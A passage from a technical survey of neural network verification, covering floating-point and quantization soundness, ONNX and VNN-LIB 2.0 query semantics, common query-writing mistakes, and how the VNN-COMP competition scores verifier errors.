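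Even on paper, the theory does not cover fused operations or some library routines. For example, the Winograd method combines inputs before multiplying them, so it never computes the products that the bound describes. The theory also excludes activation functions whose evaluation introduces rounding error, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

### Following one order of operations

A verifier can avoid much of this slack if it knows exactly how the program runs. Szász and colleagues proved that, for sums, outward-rounded intervals contain the program's result if the interval calculation performs the same additions in the same order and format. The engineer then has to fix the library, processor, batch size and number of threads, and repeat the verification if a change to any of them alters the order.

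Accounting for floating-point error also makes the verifier less efficient. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, directed rounding rules out the standard linear-algebra libraries, which graphics processors depend on for speed. GPUPoly's precautions double its memory use and more than double the number of operations.

To cover other orders of addition as well, GPUPoly moves the ends of each term's interval outward to the next floating-point number before adding. This is not enough in general. For example, suppose the terms are nine ones and ω = 2²⁴ in binary32, and the verifier adds the ones first. Its lower bound for the sum of the ones is just under 9, and its lower bound for ω is ω − 1, so the total, rounded down, is ω + 6. A program that starts with ω loses each 1 to rounding and returns ω, which is below the verifier's bound.

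Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, put the rounding error into a mixed-integer program. Their tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network by one in real arithmetic whose intervals are wide enough to contain the rounded values. It then encodes that network exactly. On the small network, an encoding of this kind could replace y = h1 + h2 by

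(1 − u)(h1 + h2) ≤ y ≤ (1 + u)(h1 + h2),

because one addition has a relative error of at most u. The either-or variables for the ReLUs stay as they were. The largest possible y is now 1 + u, about 1.00000006 in binary32, which is ten times closer to the truth than the bound from spectral norms. A violation in this model may still be a false alarm, since the solver can choose a rounding error that the program never makes.

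FMIPVerify verified robustness for floating-point ReLU networks considerably better than MIPVerify. But as Murray notes, its test images had only 7 × 7 pixels, and the networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's. The approach also needs a solver with safe bounds or exact arithmetic to give a guarantee at the scale of the rounding error in the example above, because Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is larger than that error.

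SMT solvers can model every rounded operation exactly, without over-approximating the rounding error, but neural network verifiers generally avoid this because it is too slow.

### Networks that compute in integers

Using integers removes most of the difficulty, because adding them in a different order gives the same result as long as nothing overflows. An attacker therefore can't hide a backdoor that depends on the order of additions. Many small devices already run networks on integers because integer arithmetic needs less memory and power.

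Converting a network to integers is called quantization. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which an integer q stands for the real number s·(q − z), where s is a scale factor and z is the integer that represents zero. The conversion rounds each weight to the nearest such number and clips values outside the representable range. For example, with z = 0 and s = 1/64, signed 8-bit integers cover the range from −2 to just under 2.

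In this format, the small network has only 129 possible inputs between −1 and 1, stored as the integers from −64 to 64. The program returns the absolute value of its input, so the output is at most 64, which stands for 1. This proves y ≤ 1 for the program itself, with no extra margin. A computer could also check the bound by trying all 129 inputs. An image with hundreds of pixels has too many possible values to try them all, so larger networks still need a verifier.

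Some rounding remains. The sum in each layer is usually too large for the next layer's format, so the program rescales it and rounds again. A verifier has to model this step exactly, including how the program handles ties and values outside the range. The step follows a few definite rules, which are far easier to state than every order in which a graphics processor might add the terms.

Bit-precise methods translate the integer program into a logical formula. Each bit becomes a true-or-false variable, and each addition or multiplication becomes a small circuit. The formula grows quickly because one layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons contains about 100,000 multiplications. Mixed-integer encodings can keep each neuron's sum as one equation and usually scale better.

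In theory, finite precision need not make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that for linear properties, which include robustness, the problem stays in NP, just as in exact rational arithmetic. Every violation therefore has a short certificate, though finding one may still be slow. Properties that refer to individual bits can be harder to verify. For these, the problem is in PSPACE if the network uses fixed-point numbers, or floating-point numbers with a bounded exponent. General floating point may be harder still, because adding a very large number to a very small one requires lining up digits that are far apart.

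An exact model of the stored integers also allows proofs about damaged weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether an attacker who flips bits in memory can break a property. The tool first computes safe bounds that cover all possible flips. If these bounds are inconclusive, it builds an equivalent mixed-integer program. The paper describes the tool as sound and complete, but the tool passes this program to an ordinary solver, so the claim also depends on the solver's numerical soundness.

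A quantized network is a different function from the original, so a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a parallel method for proving that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than some δ. If a property has been proved for the original with a margin of at least δ, it then also holds for the quantized network. This may be useful when an engineer has verified the original and later needs a smaller version.

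Control systems are an obvious use for such results because their processors often use fixed-point arithmetic. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that current safety verification for neural controllers assumes real numbers. This mismatch could matter more in control than in image classification. A controller's rounded output changes the state of the machine, which becomes the next input, so small errors can build up over many steps.

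### Certificates for secret networks

Fixed-point arithmetic can also introduce errors that the network itself did not have. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a supplier prove that a network is robust or fair without revealing its weights. These proofs work with integers modulo a large prime, so the certifier has to represent fractions as fixed-point numbers, which loses more precision than ordinary floating point would.

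*Azkaban* (Das, Baluta and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier protocols did not account for this problem. They directly translated certification methods designed for real numbers, so rounding could make a false certificate pass. The mistake is easy to miss because "soundness" has a different meaning in cryptography, where a protocol is sound if a cheating supplier can't get a false statement accepted. But the statement "this fixed-point calculation gave a positive margin" can be true even when the network is not robust.

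Their system, Azkaban, replaces the direct translation with interval operations that remain safe in this arithmetic, including efficient methods for division and for sums of products. It supports convolutional networks as well as simpler ones. It produces proofs of individual fairness, the property that similar people receive similar decisions, up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system. It is also the first such system to certify robustness.

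These intervals provide numerical soundness only, so a network that the supplier runs in ordinary floating point still needs its own error bound.

### Verifying the source code

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs. General-purpose software verifiers take a C program containing an assertion and try to prove that no input makes the assertion fail. They model C's number formats, so in principle they can account for every rounding, type conversion and overflow.

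Manino and colleagues used NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in C, to test how well this works. The property is true in 450 of the problems and false in the other 462. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order of operations, so they used two tools that turn networks into C code for microcontrollers.

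For functions of a single binary32 number, trying every possible input established the right answer. Of 115 properties that hold for common mathematical and activation functions in real arithmetic, such as never decreasing, 29 fail in binary32.

On average, the eight software verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong. These errors include false alarms as well as false proofs, so the figure is not a rate of unsoundness, but it is still far too high for tools meant to provide certainty. The verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each problem and could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

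Giving verifiers explicit code for mathematical functions made little difference when Manino and colleagues tried it with two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. Missing definitions had seemed a likely cause of the difficulty, because the C standard does not fix the exact results of functions such as the exponential, so a verifier may have no definition of what a call to one returns. CORE-MATH aims to return the correctly rounded result every time, and its algorithms have formal proofs. That neither library helped much suggests that the main obstacle is something else, probably the sheer number of floating-point operations.

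The benchmark's answers are less certain for 125 of the true properties. For these, Manino and colleagues had to trust verifiers from VNN-COMP, whose results apply to real arithmetic, so a property could be true of f but false of the C program. They checked the false properties by running the known counterexamples through the C code. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of 208 properties, and they left out the other two.

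A proof about C code still depends on assumptions about the deployment environment. A compiler may fuse a multiplication with an addition, or link the program to a different mathematical library, and the device then computes something slightly different from what the verifier analysed. The approach suits microcontrollers best, because engineers compile and install the generated C code itself. A network that runs in PyTorch on a graphics processor has no comparable source file.

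The tools may improve. Manino and colleagues mostly tested versions from 2024, and most of the verifiers had made large gains on an earlier edition of the benchmark within a year of its release. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the annual software verification competition in 2026, but its effect on the tools has been more moderate so far.

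## Do the network file and the query say what was meant?

People and conversion programs produce the ONNX file and the query that a verifier reads. If either contains a mistake, the verifier can bound every rounding error and produce a correct proof, but about a different network or question from the one intended.

### From the training software to the verifier

Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch or TensorFlow and then export it to ONNX. An ONNX file stores the network as a graph. Each node applies one operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, to arrays of numbers called tensors, and the edges show where each result goes next. The file also contains the weights and the version number of the operator set, or opset, that it uses. The verifier then translates the graph into its own internal form, and either the export or this translation can change the function the network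 computes.

It can be hard to tell whether a translation is correct, because ONNX does not define all its operators precisely. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that as of May 2026 ONNX had no formal semantics, or complete mathematical definition of what a file computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation described convolution, the basic operation of image classifiers, in one sentence without a formula and referred readers to other software for details. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is less critical, stating that ONNX does specify a mathematical semantics but that some operator definitions lack critical details. Operators with many settings are riskier than matrix multiplication and ReLU, which leave little room for doubt.

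The meaning of an operator can also change between versions. For example, Softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Up to opset 12, by default it flattened everything after the first dimension and normalised all those values together. Since opset 13, it has by default normalised along the last dimension only. For a 1 × 2 × 2 tensor of zeros, the older rule gives four values of 0.25 and the newer rule four values of 0.5. A verifier that applied one rule to a file written for the other would analyse a different function.

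Verifiers also lag behind the ONNX format. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), ONNX defined 193 operators, while the internal form of CAISAR, a platform that passes problems to several verifiers, supported a subset of opset 13. LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts ONNX, has announced more operators for generative AI.

A working group formed in 2024 is trying to define part of ONNX precisely enough for certification, in a safety-related profile called SONNX. Jenn presented initial results in *SONNX* at a 2026 conference, but Roy and colleagues report that the group has announced no release date. A more concrete product is *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of specifications and proofs for a few operators, including addition and the sigmoid. Each operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, a formal definition in Why3 (a platform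 for proving programs correct), and a program on C-style arrays that is proved to meet the definition. Why3 turns this program into C code. The only whole network in the collection is a logistic regression, so the work is far from covering the networks that people verify.

TorchLean, a framework in the proof assistant Lean, takes another route and uses one definition of a network for both running and verifying it.

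Export can merge layers as well. Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales each neuron's value z to

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β,

where μ and σ² are the neuron's mean and variance during training, γ and β are learned, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, all of these numbers are fixed, so the layer is affine and a converter can fold it into the affine layer before it. The folded network is the same function on real numbers, but its weights are new products that the converter has rounded.

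A converter also has to preserve c, whose default is 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch and 10⁻³ in Keras, another training library. Replacing the Keras value with the PyTorch one would barely change a neuron with a variance of 1, but for a neuron with a variance of 0.001 it would make the factor that multiplies z − μ about 41% too large. Exporting the network in training mode is also a mistake, because the layer then uses the mean and variance of the current batch of inputs.

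If the verifier doesn't support an operator, the engineer has to rewrite the network. Ladner and colleagues list one 2026 entry, Bright, that handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and another, Agate, that could not process operators whose output shape depends on the input. Some rewrites are exact for real numbers but can fail in binary32. For example, the larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), but if a = 1 and b = −2²⁴, then a − b rounds to 2²⁴ and the formula returns 0 instead of 1. A proof about the rewritten file then holds for the original function but not necessarily for the original program.

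A simple safeguard is to run the trained network and the exported file on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the export of the |x| network loses the neuron h2, the outputs differ for every negative x. ONNX's checker would not catch this error, because a file that describes ReLU(x) is valid. ONNX's security documentation also warns that loading a file does not run the checker, so a program must call it separately. Comparing outputs can still miss a difference on inputs that nobody tried.

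### Models rewritten to fit the format

VNN-LIB 1.0, the query format that VNN-COMP has used since its second year, can refer to only one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. Benchmark authors have therefore changed their networks before verification, moving parts of the properties into them. In LinearizeNN, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller must stay close to a linear function of its input, so the benchmark adds a connection that copies the input to the output, followed by another linear layer. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the property involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express. The network file therefore includes the formulas that measure how far the settings violate the grid's limits.

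These additions leave the original function intact, but they split the property across two files. Someone who reviews only the query would not notice a mistake in the added layers. Roy and colleagues also object that merging several models into one file means verifying a different file from the ones deployed. Merging is also inefficient, because a verifier cannot easily reuse bounds between two copies of a network that it receives as one graph.

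Other benchmarks replace the function altogether. NN4Sys includes a database index that originally consisted of several small networks, and the first one's prediction decided which one ran next. Verifiers cannot easily handle this switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the same job. LSNC-ReLU replaces the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone with a small network trained to approximate them. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of its object detector with a much smaller network.

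Such substitutions are reasonable in a competition, where the aim is to compare verifiers. But a proof that the approximate drone is stable shows that the drone itself is stable only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### From feet to numbers near zero

A requirement about the world concerns distances, speeds or sentences, while the network receives a vector of numbers that usually lie near zero. This difference is the embedding gap, and the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow intruder shows how to cross it in a simple case. In full, the distance threshold is 55,947.691 feet. Before the program calls the network, it subtracts 19,791.091 from the distance and divides by 60,261:

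(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6.

The other quantities have their own constants, and the output is scaled too:

| Quantity | Requirement | Subtract | Divide by | Line in the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | At least 55,947.691 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | X0 ≥ 0.6 |
| Aircraft's speed | At least 1,145 | 650 | 1,100 | X3 ≥ 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed | At most 60 | 600 | 1,200 | X4 ≤ −0.45 |
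| Score for "do nothing" | Below 1,500 | 7.5189 | 373.95 | Y0 ≥ 3.9911 |

The last line reverses the inequality because the query describes a counterexample. If the engineer forgot to scale the output and wrote Y0 ≥ 1500, the query would cover only scores above roughly 561,000. A verifier could easily prove that no such score occurs, but the proof would not establish the intended limit of 1500.

Rounding can also exclude inputs that the query was meant to cover. For a threshold of exactly 55,947 feet, the bound is about 0.599989. A query that rounds this up to 0.6 leaves out about eight inches of the intended range. Rounding lower input limits down and upper limits up avoids this.

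Many image classification programs also rescale their inputs, subtracting an average brightness from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. If the deviation is 0.25, a brightness change of 1/255 becomes a change of 4/255 in the network's input, and a query that allows only 1/255 covers a quarter of the brightness change the engineer meant to allow. The unit of ε also differs between benchmarks. One for vision transformers uses 1/255, while one for traffic signs uses values from 1 to 15, presumably because its networks take brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Putting the scaling into the ONNX file as a first layer lets the engineer write the query in ordinary units, provided that the deployed program doesn't scale the image again.

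Some requirements can't be converted into a query by a formula. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, includes the requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Variants of sentences in which users ask this were generated by changing characters and words and by rephrasing the sentences with a language model. A separate model then turned each variant into a vector. The query covers the smallest box containing the vectors for all variants of one sentence, and the property is that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as the question.

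A proof therefore covers every variant that the authors generated, but a rephrasing they did not generate may lie outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning. The claim that the classifier recognises this question however the user phrases it is much stronger than the one in the query.

### Mistakes in the query

Cordeiro and colleagues note that the writer of a VNN-LIB query has to negate the property by hand. Some mistakes make the query too easy to satisfy, which leads to false alarms. Mistakes that make it impossible to satisfy are dangerous, because the user then takes "unsatisfiable" as proof that the property holds. The table shows three such mistakes for the |x| network with x between −1 and 1.

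| Intended property | Correct query | Faulty query |
|---|---|---|
| y < 1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1 |
| −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and (y < −0.5 or y > 0.5) | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y < −0.5 and y > 0.5 |
| y ≤ 0.5 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 0.5 | x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 and y > 0.5 |

All three properties are false, since y = 1 at x = 1. But the faulty queries are all unsatisfiable, so even a perfect verifier would report the properties as proved.

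In the first row, the negation of "less than" is "at least", and the faulty query misses the boundary value, where the two sides are equal. Some tools can't process strict inequalities, as was true of Agate's query parser in 2026. It is then safe to replace y > 1.5 with y ≥ 1.5, because the verifier has to prove a slightly stronger property, but it is not safe to replace ≥ with >.

The second mistake is easy to make because all the assertions in a VNN-LIB file must hold at once, so writing the two alternatives as separate assertions turns "or" into "and". In a robustness query for a ten-class classifier, a counterexample needs only one of the nine other scores to match or exceed the correct class's score, so the query must join nine conditions with "or".

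In ACAS Xu, however, the network advises the action with the lowest score. Under one of its properties, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A counterexample is an input for which the score of "clear of conflict" is at most each of the other four scores, so the query must join these four conditions with "and". Someone who copied the pattern from an image benchmark would get both the direction of the inequalities and the connective wrong.

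Ties between classes cause a related problem. Suppose a classifier gives two classes a score of 0 for every input. If a counterexample requires the other class to score strictly higher, a verifier can prove that every input robustly belongs to the first class and also that every input robustly belongs to the second. Szász and colleagues use the robustness condition f(x) ≥ 0, which accepts ties in this way. When scores tie, the deployed program still has to return one class, often the first in its list. Treating a tie as a counterexample removes the contradiction, but it also rejects some inputs for which the program would pick the right class.

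The third row's precondition is empty. No input satisfies it, so any statement about all inputs that satisfy it is true, including that y is both above 5 and below −5. Swapped limits are easy to see when there is one input, but a query for an image has hundreds or thousands of limits. Mixing units can also make the precondition empty, for example if one line requires a distance of at least 0.6 and another at most 0.5 because the query's author used different constants. A good check is to delete the condition on the output and run the query again. The verifier should then find an input immediately.

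A stored image usually has 256 brightness levels per colour, but the query also allows every real number between them. With ε = 1/255, most pixel values have only three permitted levels. As with inputs that mean "yes" or "no", a proof for the whole interval also holds for the permitted levels, but a counterexample may fall between them. Rounding it to the nearest levels may restore the correct class, so the engineer should round it and run the network again.

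Shortening ε is riskier. The value 1/255 is slightly above 0.00392, so if someone types 0.0039, the original is the only stored image the proof covers.

### Generating the query from a higher-level statement

Specification languages can automate much of this work. In Vehicle, the user writes the property in the units of the problem, along with the function that converts those units into a vector. For the program that divides an angle by 90 before calling the |x| network, the user could state that for every angle from −180 to 180, the network's output at angle/90 is at most 1.5. Vehicle's compiler must then derive the range −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, negate the claim and write the query. This would avoid the earlier mistake of checking only −1 to 1, and the verifier would find the counterexample x = 2, which represents 180 degrees.

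Vehicle also checks types, including tensor dimensions, before it calls a verifier. A Vehicle extract in the paper by Cordeiro and colleagues shows why this is useful. It defines a predicate `robust` that takes a label and then an image, but the final property calls `robustAround`, which the extract does not define, with the image first. If these are supposed to be the same predicate, the type checker would reject the property. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the same property is a text file of a few thousand inequalities, and no type check would catch such a mistake.

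Vehicle can also translate a specification into a training objective that encourages the network to satisfy the property, and into a version for the proof assistant Agda, where the user can prove properties of the surrounding program. The language attaches datasets directly to properties, so the user can request robustness around every image in a file without writing each query. Its main practical limitation is verifier support, as its *Verifier Backends* page lists only Marabou.

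CAISAR connects to many more verifiers and can combine them. Its language is based on WhyML, the language of Why3, and it too handles datasets and properties of several networks. But its types cannot record an input's dimensions, so it may detect some mismatches only at run time.

Both tools add a compiler to the trusted base. They also cannot check that the specification and the deployed program use the same conversion. If the specification divides by 90 and somebody later changes the program to divide by 60, the old proof no longer applies, and neither tool would detect the mismatch.

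### Four defects in VNN-LIB 1.0

Even a generated query needs a format that every verifier interprets in the same way. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, described the first version of VNN-LIB alongside a tool for converting networks to the standard. VNN-LIB borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. Roy and colleagues identify four defects in it:

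| Missing from version 1.0 | Consequence | Remedy in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A formal syntax | Verifiers accept different, incompatible variants | A grammar, with shared parsers |
| Expressive power | Users merge models to state a property of several networks | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| Number types | A query cannot specify whether it concerns floating-point or real numbers | A declared type for every tensor |
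| A formal semantics | Nobody can prove that a verifier or query generator treats queries correctly | A mathematical definition of "satisfiable" |

The first defect had practical effects. Each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. *TorchVNNLIB*, a developer's account of writing a fast converter for these files, describes files in circulation that contain nested conditions and non-standard operators. If a parser misreads an unfamiliar file instead of rejecting it, the tool may check a different property from the one intended.

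### VNN-LIB 2.0

The new version began as the project of two master's students. Daggitt (2025), in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, circulated a draft to the verification community in July 2025. The final standard followed in December, with parsers for C++, Python and Julia. In the new format, the query for the property y ≤ 1.5 of the |x| network is:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

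(declare-network absolute
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The declaration introduces a network with one input number and one output number, both of type `real`. The first two assertions are the precondition, and the third is the negated postcondition. The name `absolute` is only a label. The user links it to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, so the same query still works after the network is exported again with different internal names.

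A query can now also compare two runs of a network. The |x| network should give the same output for x and −x. To check this, the user adds a second declaration after the first and replaces the last assertion with two new ones:

```
(declare-network mirror
  (equal-to absolute)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (== V[0] (- X[0])))
(assert (!= W[0] Y[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line requires both declarations to use the same model file. A verifier can therefore reuse what it computes for one copy on the other, and users don't have to build a merged model. The keyword `isomorphic-to` covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

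Giving such queries a precise meaning was harder than it is for SMT-LIB. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB query depends on an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and changes with each release. Roy and colleagues solved this with a network theory, which lists everything a model format has to provide: its number types, its tensors and models, their typing rules, the function each model computes, and the meaning of arithmetic and comparisons. VNN-LIB defines the rest in terms of this list. Each opset gives a different network theory, and the verifier reads the opset from the model file. If two models in a query use different opsets, the verifier should currently report an error.

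The definition of a query's meaning then has two steps. Given the models and some values for all inputs, the first step applies the models to compute every declared output and hidden value. The second step evaluates the assertions with these values. The query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true. For the first query above, with f* again standing for the function in the ONNX file, this means:

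there is an x with x ≥ −1, x ≤ 1 and f*(x) > 1.5.

The type rules reject many malformed queries before verification starts. Each index must lie within the declared shape, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. The standard does not convert between types automatically, even from a 16-bit to a 32-bit float. The network theory determines whether a constant belongs to a type, and would normally accept 0.5 as a `float32` but not as an `int32`.

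Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, which checks that its definitions fit together. This helps prevent a common flaw in written standards, where the grammar allows an expression that the semantics does not define. Researchers can now use the Agda version to prove that a query generator or a verifier follows the standard, but it does not prove that the separate C++ parser is correct. The Agda version also leaves the network theory as a parameter. Until someone writes a formal semantics for an ONNX opset, the meaning of a query is precise except for the meaning of its model file.

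### One query over real numbers or floats

The word `real` in the example lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers. Roy and colleagues included this option because most verifiers work that way, and they did not want to declare them all non-compliant. Formally, they build a second network theory from the first, with the same model files but a single number type, and it interprets each model as a real-valued function. Whoever writes a query with this type accepts that the result may be wrong for the running network.

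If the author replaces `real` with `float32`, the inputs range over binary32 numbers, and the network, arithmetic and comparisons all follow the theory's floating-point rules. This change can reverse the answer. For the deceptive version of the |x| network, which adds and subtracts 2²⁴, the property y ≥ 0.5 for x between 0.5 and 1 holds over the reals, so its query is unsatisfiable. Over binary32, with additions from left to right, every such x is a counterexample.

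The declared type shows whether a proof concerns f or a floating-point computation, which version 1.0 left open, but it doesn't fully describe the deployed program. A network theory assigns one function to each model, so each input has one output, whereas a deployed program may produce different outputs for the same input. A verifier could therefore answer a `float32` query correctly for one order of additions and still miss a violation on a machine that uses another order. The 2026 competition deals with this for counterexamples by fixing one version of the software that runs them.

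### How far verifiers have adopted it

Benchmark authors adopted the new format quickly. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in version 2.0. Those four include two sets of ACAS Xu queries that compare networks or runs. PyRAT's developers added support for queries with several networks, and CORA, a verifier from Munich, also entered both ACAS Xu comparisons. Other tools do not yet fully support version 2.0. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, and Ladner and colleagues report that tools used the old files whenever the new ones contained something they did not recognise. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

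A verifier can support version 2.0 without supporting all of it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) describes named subsets of the language for verifiers with different abilities, and a standard command that reports what a verifier supports. The VNN-LIB project has begun to collect this information in a searchable database, which should help users find a verifier that supports, for example, a particular operator. The floating-point reading is probably the hardest part to support, since a verifier can parse `float32` without doing the work needed to bound rounding errors.

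### What a precise query leaves open

A query can be well typed and still not express what its author meant. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and five outputs, so the type checker cannot detect that a user has supplied the wrong one. VNN-LIB 2.0 also matches inputs to the ONNX file by their order. If a network takes two inputs of the same type and shape, such as images from a left and a right camera, declaring them in the wrong order produces a valid query with the cameras swapped.

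Choosing the inputs also takes judgement. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network only needs to behave well on inputs it could receive in practice, but for most tasks nobody can define that set mathematically. Authors usually approximate it with small regions around known examples, which may include images that no camera would produce.

Above all, no format can guarantee that the property is the right one. When the intruder is distant and slow, a pilot would probably want ACAS Xu to advise doing nothing. The property for this case only requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score, so a network that scores "do nothing" at 1,400 and "strong left" at 10 satisfies the property but advises a strong left turn.

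## How often are verifiers wrong, and how can one tell?

Nobody knows exactly how often verifiers are wrong. A counterexample makes a "violated" verdict easy to check, but on a hard problem there may be no independent way to check a "proved" verdict. A failed search for counterexamples is only weak evidence that the property holds, since the search may have missed one.

A case of this occurred in the 2023 competition, on a benchmark of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed the benchmark and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, had filtered out the problems for which projected gradient descent (PGD) found a counterexample. PGD, the standard attack on classifiers, moves the input in small steps that shrink the correct class's lead, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The verifier Marabou reported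 proofs for all the problems in the benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### How the competition counts errors

In VNN-COMP 2025, a tool gained 10 points for a correct verdict, lost 150 for an incorrect one, and scored zero for "unknown" or a timeout. Guessing therefore raised a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right.

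The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they require any tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample. They run the network on that counterexample in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and ignore the output the tool recorded. If the run violates the property, every "proved" verdict on that problem counts as an error. If no tool submits a valid counterexample, every "proved" verdict counts as correct. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe the competition as settling disagreements over numerical tolerances by majority vote, but under the 2025 rules a single valid counterexample overrides any number of "proved" verdicts.

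Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice. One rule accepted a counterexample only if the run violated the property exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the figures for the main track:

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Correct proofs, no tolerance | Correct proofs, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
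| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |

Each tool gained as many errors as it lost proofs; CORA, for example, has 18 more errors and 18 fewer proofs. The extra errors are therefore all "proved" verdicts that a newly accepted counterexample overturned. The errors under the strict rule are harder to interpret, because they also include missing counterexamples. No tool's count of correct "violated" verdicts changed, so one can't tell from the tables where the newly accepted counterexamples came from.

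Some of the overturned proofs may have been correct. For example, on the network that computes |x|, the property y ≤ 1 is true for x between −1 and 1. But the output at x = 1 is exactly 1, which would count as a violation under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so a verifier with a correct proof would lose 150 points.

The organisers tried the tolerance because they had found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions. Rounding differs between machines, so an output just past the limit on the tool's hardware may fall just inside it on the organisers' hardware. Both outputs can belong to r(x), the set of outputs the deployed program can return. Neither output determines whether f, the function on real numbers, violates the property.

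Even if every error in the tolerant column was a false proof, the rates are low for most tools: about 0.2% of "proved" verdicts for PyRAT, 1.2% for NeuralSAT, 2.2% for CORA and 2.5% for NNV. These figures include only the errors that somebody detected. SobolBox's rate is 37%, which is unsurprising because it infers its bounds from samples.

The penalty is also weaker than it looks. SobolBox's 382 additional errors should have reduced its score by 57,300 points, but its overall score fell only from 593 to 529. The organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, but even after scaling, an unlimited penalty would have removed more than 500 points, because the largest benchmark has only 1,080 problems. Apparently a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero, so a tool already at zero there loses no points for further errors.

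### The 2026 rules

For 2026 the organisers tried to stop tolerances from changing the problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample's input must now satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, using fixed software versions and the CPU of whichever machine type the tool's team chose. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overturns other tools' proofs. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the other tools keep their points.

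Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn full points. For the |x| network and the property y ≤ 1.00005, a tool may submit x = 1 as a counterexample and score 10 points, although the property is true. The rule protects correct proofs near the limit but also rewards some false alarms. A false proof can also go undetected if rounding in the reference run hides the violation. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no software version can settle such borderline cases for every machine.

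α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it combines most of the methods that other verifiers use. Agate came last, partly because a late bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples made them invalid. The replay in ONNX Runtime exposes that sort of bug immediately. A bug in the code that produces proofs can go unnoticed for years, however quickly or slowly someone wrote it.

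### Formulas disguised as networks

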